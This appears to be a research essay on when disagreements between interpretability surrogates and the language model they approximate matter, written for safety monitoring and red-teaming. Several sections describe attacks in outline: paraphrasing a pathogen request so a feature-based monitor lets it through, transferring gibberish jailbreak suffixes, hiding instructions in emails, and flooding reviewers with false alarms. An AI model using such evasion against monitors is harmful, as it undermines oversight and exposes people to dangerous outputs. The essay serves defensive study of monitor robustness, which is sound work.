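False alarms matter more if the surrogate itself is deployed. For example, a company might save money by using a small distilled copy to answer users, who would then be exposed to any misbehaviour by the copy.

### Explaining ordinary text

The greater-than circuit is meant to explain how GPT-2 small completes a range of years. If the model and the circuit predict different years after a string of gibberish, that doesn't weaken the circuit's explanation of ordinary dates. A researcher can set this disagreement aside if the published claim is about ordinary sentences.

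Disagreements on the task's own sentences are harder to set aside. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that we can't claim to truly understand the model if the circuit behaves differently from it on some fraction of those sentences, even if the two match well on average. But they tested only inputs from the task, so one can accept their argument and still ignore disagreements on gibberish.

Setting aside disagreements on unnatural inputs is harder to justify when the explanation is about how the network reaches its answers, because a surrogate can produce the right outputs by the wrong method. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example, in which a network replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. A transcoder trained on random lists learned to do the same. When one particular list (three 1s followed by zeros) made up 5% of the training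 data, the transcoder also learned a feature that recognises this list and outputs a memorised answer, although the original network processes that list like any other. Training favours using few features, and one memorised feature can replace three.

An example with invented weights shows how such a surrogate might fail. Suppose the memorised feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result in all three places, while the ordinary features are inactive whenever the three numbers are equal. For 1, 1, 1, the surrogate gives 3 − 2 = 1, which is correct. For 2, 2, 2, which is outside the training range of −1 to 1, it gives 6 − 2 = 4, while the network gives 2. The surrogate's mechanism was already wrong for 1, 1, 1, and its output for 2, 2, 2 reveals the error.

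Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, thinks this kind of error threatens the hope for explanations people can deeply trust, because a different mechanism may generalise differently away from the training data. He is less worried about tools that only describe what a network's activations contain, since a description can leave out the computation without misleading anyone. His note is informal, and he asks readers to treat it with low confidence.

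Small changes to an input can also expose the error. If we raise the first number slightly from 1, the network changes only its first output, but the memorised feature raises all three. Olah proposes training transcoders to match the network's response to small changes like this, and doing so removed the memorised feature in his example. Researchers who want to explain ordinary behaviour could therefore test the mechanism on inputs close to ordinary text.

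### Monitoring live traffic

A monitor has to deal with whatever people send. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an auditor who decides whether to block a request by reading the most active features of a surrogate. The auditor blocks a request about growing a pathogen because the top features concern biological cultures. After a small change of wording, the request is still readable and still dangerous, but the top features concern workplace culture, so the auditor lets it through.

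They measured how often features change in sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five small open models, nine surrogates in all. For each one they compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. When they replaced one word with a synonym, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 stayed on the list, depending on the surrogate. When a language model reworded the whole sentence, roughly 5 to 14 stayed. (They report the overlap as a ratio averaged over layers, so these counts are approximate.)

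Some of the surrogates' new features may correctly reflect a change in the language model, whose own next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. A dictionary synonym can also have the wrong sense in context. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that the features should stay the same only if the model is robust. This doesn't help an auditor much, because the dangerous request gets through whether the change comes from the surrogate or the model.

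Li and colleagues distinguish co-operative from adversarial settings in their work on autoencoders. In a co-operative setting, the person who supplies an explanation and the person who reads it want the same thing. By contrast, a user trying to get a harmful request past a monitor doesn't want the monitor's reading to be accurate. So a feature list that is good enough for a researcher studying a model may be unsuitable for a monitor, even if both use the same surrogate.

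False alarms on gibberish matter less, since blocking a random string rarely stops anyone from doing something useful. They do more harm when the input is code, misspelled text or a low-resource language, to which a model may also assign low probability. An attacker could also trigger false alarms on purpose to overwhelm reviewers, though none of the studies here tested this.

### Supporting a safety guarantee

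A guarantee has to hold for every input it covers, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. Ladner and Althoff propose a guarantee for surrogates of single layers. Let H be a set of possible activations at a layer, M(h) the output of the network's component for activations h, and S(h) the surrogate's output. The surrogate is δ-equivalent to the component on H if

max |M(h) − S(h)| ≤ δ, for every h in H

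where the maximum is over all the numbers in the output. For a sparse autoencoder, which only has to rebuild its input, M(h) is h itself.

Finding the smallest δ exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers compute a lower and an upper bound on it. An attack searches H for large differences, and the largest one it finds is the lower bound. A verifier, a program that calculates with whole sets of activations instead of single points, proves an upper bound that no difference in H can exceed. If the attack finds a difference of 0.4 and the verifier proves a bound of 0.9, the smallest valid δ is between 0.4 and 0.9.

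Ladner and Althoff trained an autoencoder for GPT-2 with such sets, which cut the proven limit by about 90% at one layer. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive every change in the set, perhaps because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to paraphrase. They also warn that a faithful surrogate can lack a feature for some unsafe behaviour.

The sets are built from paraphrases, so a disagreement on a gibberish suffix would probably fall outside them and leave the guarantee intact. In that case, the guarantee couldn't support a claim that the surrogate is safe against suffixes. It doesn't fully cover paraphrases yet either, because current verifiers can't follow a set of inputs through a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff instead draw a region around the activations of sampled paraphrases at each layer, and the activations of an unsampled paraphrase could fall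 outside that region.

The region also contains activations that no text produces. A large difference at one of those points raises the proven limit even though no attacker can cause it. A monitor's operator could reasonably ignore this disagreement, but the verifier has to count it.

### Finding weaknesses

Attackers already find weaknesses in closed chatbots by building suffixes on an open one. Developers could do the same with a surrogate that takes less compute to search than the original or is easier to search. Suppose a search on the surrogate produces 100 suffixes and 10 of them work on the original. The developers have found 10 real problems, and each of the 90 false alarms took one check to rule out.

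Even if a search on the surrogate finds no weaknesses, the original may have some that the surrogate lacks, as the largest model in Saiyed and colleagues' tests did. A surrogate can therefore suggest weaknesses to check for, but developers still have to search the original before they can say much about its safety.

### Does the attack have to be realistic?

The best-developed case for restricting attention to plausible attacks comes from research on images. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticised more than fifty papers on defending image classifiers against tiny changes to a picture. Many of those papers claimed to improve security, but few explained who would attack in this way or why. The standard example was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. The paper points out that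 knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works every time.

They sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

- a change to a given input that people can't detect;
- any change that preserves the content of a given input;
- any input that looks genuine to a person;
- any input that carries a required payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email;
- any input at all.

They found no convincing real case in which the attacker had to make an undetectable change. In most of their examples, the attacker had much more freedom than the defence papers allowed.

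A gibberish suffix fits this scheme better than the subtle stop sign does. The attacker needs to keep the harmful request (the payload) but can add anything else. The attacker is usually also the user, so the prompt doesn't have to convince anyone else. An indirect attack, such as instructions hidden in an email, may have to look genuine if a person will read it. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which earlier researchers made sounds that voice assistants obeyed but people couldn't understand. Whether such sounds are suspicious depends on who is there to hear them.

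The demand for realism also counts against the argument for dismissing disagreements on unnatural inputs, because that argument assumes attackers send only natural text. This assumption restricts what an attacker can do, so anyone who relies on it has to justify it for the system in question.

Setting aside disagreements on unnatural inputs might be justified if attackers can succeed with readable prompts. Known attackers of chatbots mostly use such prompts, and surrogates already fail on ordinary sentences, so a team with little time might learn more from realistic text. Gilmer and colleagues describe an even simpler threat, the "test set attack", in which someone submits ordinary inputs until the system gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed made more mistakes on ordinary inputs than an undefended model, which made them more vulnerable to this attack.

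This is a good reason to test readable inputs first, but a weaker reason never to test the others, because attackers may change methods once the easy ones stop working. In the same paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his colleagues' suggestion that a model is easier to attack if it errs on a larger part of the input space. He argued that the size of that part is mostly irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. One standard attack on images searches a set with zero volume and still finds an error with very high probability.

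The two sides can partly settle this with numbers. Suppose surrogate X disagrees with the network on 1% of ordinary requests and 90% of attack requests. After training on attacks, its replacement Y disagrees on 2% and 40%. Y has fewer disagreements overall if the attackers' share of requests, a, satisfies

a · (0.90 − 0.40) > (1 − a) · (0.02 − 0.01)

which means that a must exceed about 2%. If a disagreement on an attack does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about one request in 5,000. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison of this kind for image classifiers. One defence was worth its extra errors only if attackers of the assumed type were present at least 7.1% of the time.

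### What if a filter removes the gibberish?

If a filter reliably blocks unreadable strings, a surrogate's disagreements with the model on those strings can largely be set aside. The inputs to test are those that pass the filter. They differ from the inputs people write because they include fluent suffixes made by a search and fragments left after a filter deletes the rest of a suffix, and they may exclude some ordinary code.

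Gilmer and colleagues note that an attack method which ignores the defence always draws from the same distribution, so a defender can collect samples and learn to recognise them, but an attacker who knows about the defence can target whatever it misses. Later researchers showed that 18 published defences for image classifiers were weaker than first reported. A sound test of a surrogate would therefore run the search with the filter in place and reward it for finding strings that pass the filter.

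The filter argument also fails if the surrogate is part of the filter. A monitor that reads prompts before any other check receives all the gibberish. But a later safeguard, such as an output classifier that blocks the harmful reply, could still make the monitor's mistake harmless.

### What if every surrogate fails somewhere?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that searching for counterexamples to an interpretation is unproductive because the search will always succeed. In their view, every interpretation is an approximation that loses information, so it must depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and no interpretation is strictly faithful.

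Some simple systems are exceptions. Two small units per number reproduce Olah's absolute-value network exactly, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that a computer can efficiently check whether two decision trees always give the same answer. For large language models, the premise still seems safe, but it implies only that some errors exist. Those errors could occur on harmless strings or on an attacker's best suffixes.

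Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to report degrees of faithfulness separately for different tasks and regions of the input space, not to ignore failures. A method could then be good enough for one use but not for another. A surrogate might have one score for everyday prompts, another for code and a third for the strings that a specified search can find, so that an average would no longer hide how it does on an attacker's inputs.

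A system can also be designed to use a surrogate only within its limits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid models, where a readable component handles inputs inside a declared region and a complex model handles the rest. The share of inputs that go to the readable component measures the system's transparency. A chatbot's operator could similarly use a surrogate for prompts within its tested range and send other prompts to a check that uses more resources. The operator would need to test the boundary of that range too, since an attacker could look for prompts that the system wrongly places inside it.

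### Are the failures only quirks of the surrogate?

An unrestricted search may find strings that exploit an oddity of the surrogate. Such strings can be useless to someone studying the original network, and Li and colleagues think their attacks reveal more about the autoencoders than about the language models. If the autoencoder is the monitor, however, an attacker would want to find such oddities. An oddity can also be informative to a researcher, as the memorised list in Olah's example is, because it shows that the surrogate computes its answers differently from the original network.

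One input is seldom enough to tell an isolated quirk from a wrong mechanism. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit can match the full model on one sample and compute a very different function elsewhere. Suppose a network computes x² and a surrogate computes x. They agree when x is 1 but differ by 90 when x is 10. A surrogate that computes x² + 0.1 is wrong when x is 1, though it is a much better surrogate overall. A single disagreement can also mislead, so researchers should check nearby inputs before drawing conclusions about the mechanism.

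They should also check the search itself. Gilmer and colleagues warn against results in which a system appears safer against a stronger attacker. An unrestricted search can also return fluent text, so if it finds fewer disagreements than a search limited to fluent text, it has not worked properly. In that case, its failure to find gibberish that matters is not evidence that none exists.

### A test for a single disagreement

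These arguments suggest five questions to ask before setting a disagreement aside.

1. **Is the output consequential?** For a monitor, this means that the disagreement changes what the system allows or blocks. A different but equally harmless prediction doesn't count.
2. **Can an attacker reach the input?** The answer should name a search method, a budget and the access it requires. If the disagreement occurs only at activations that no text produces, nobody can send it.
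3. **Does it survive the filters?** Researchers should answer this with the filters that the system actually uses, and ask again when those change.
4. **Does it recur on related inputs or models?** If it does, blocking one string won't solve the problem. If it doesn't, the string can still do harm until someone blocks it, because an attacker can send it repeatedly.
5. **Does the surrogate's stated scope cover it?** A claim about ordinary sentences survives a failure on gibberish. A claim about everything a chatbot receives does not.

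Naming a dataset is not enough to state the scope. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces conflicting verdicts on the same explanation to three choices: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. The paper applies this to the notices lenders send when they refuse credit, and finds that the setting justifies some of the choices and leaves others open. For a safety monitor, there is a strong reason to include an attacker's inputs in the comparisons and not to let an average over all inputs hide the results on them.

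Researchers can report a scope and still have chosen it to favour their preferred explanation, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes, so it is best to state the scope before testing. If they exclude gibberish only after a surrogate fails on it, they have narrowed their claim, and anyone relying on the original needs to know.

The table applies the questions to three invented disagreements in a monitor whose scope is all live traffic.

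| Question | Random characters; both models predict harmless replies | Gibberish suffix; the monitor misses a harmful reply | Fluent suffix; the monitor misses a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reachable? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Survives the filters? | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Recurs? | Yes | Yes | On similar suffixes |
| In scope? | Yes | Only if it gets through | Yes |
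| Decision | Set aside | Set aside while the filter holds | Fix, or add another safeguard |

Some of the answers will be "unknown". If researchers use the surrogate only to explain the model's behavior on ordinary text, they can leave the questions about attackers and filters open without weakening their claim. An operator who relies on the surrogate as a safeguard should treat an unknown answer as a reason to run the search.
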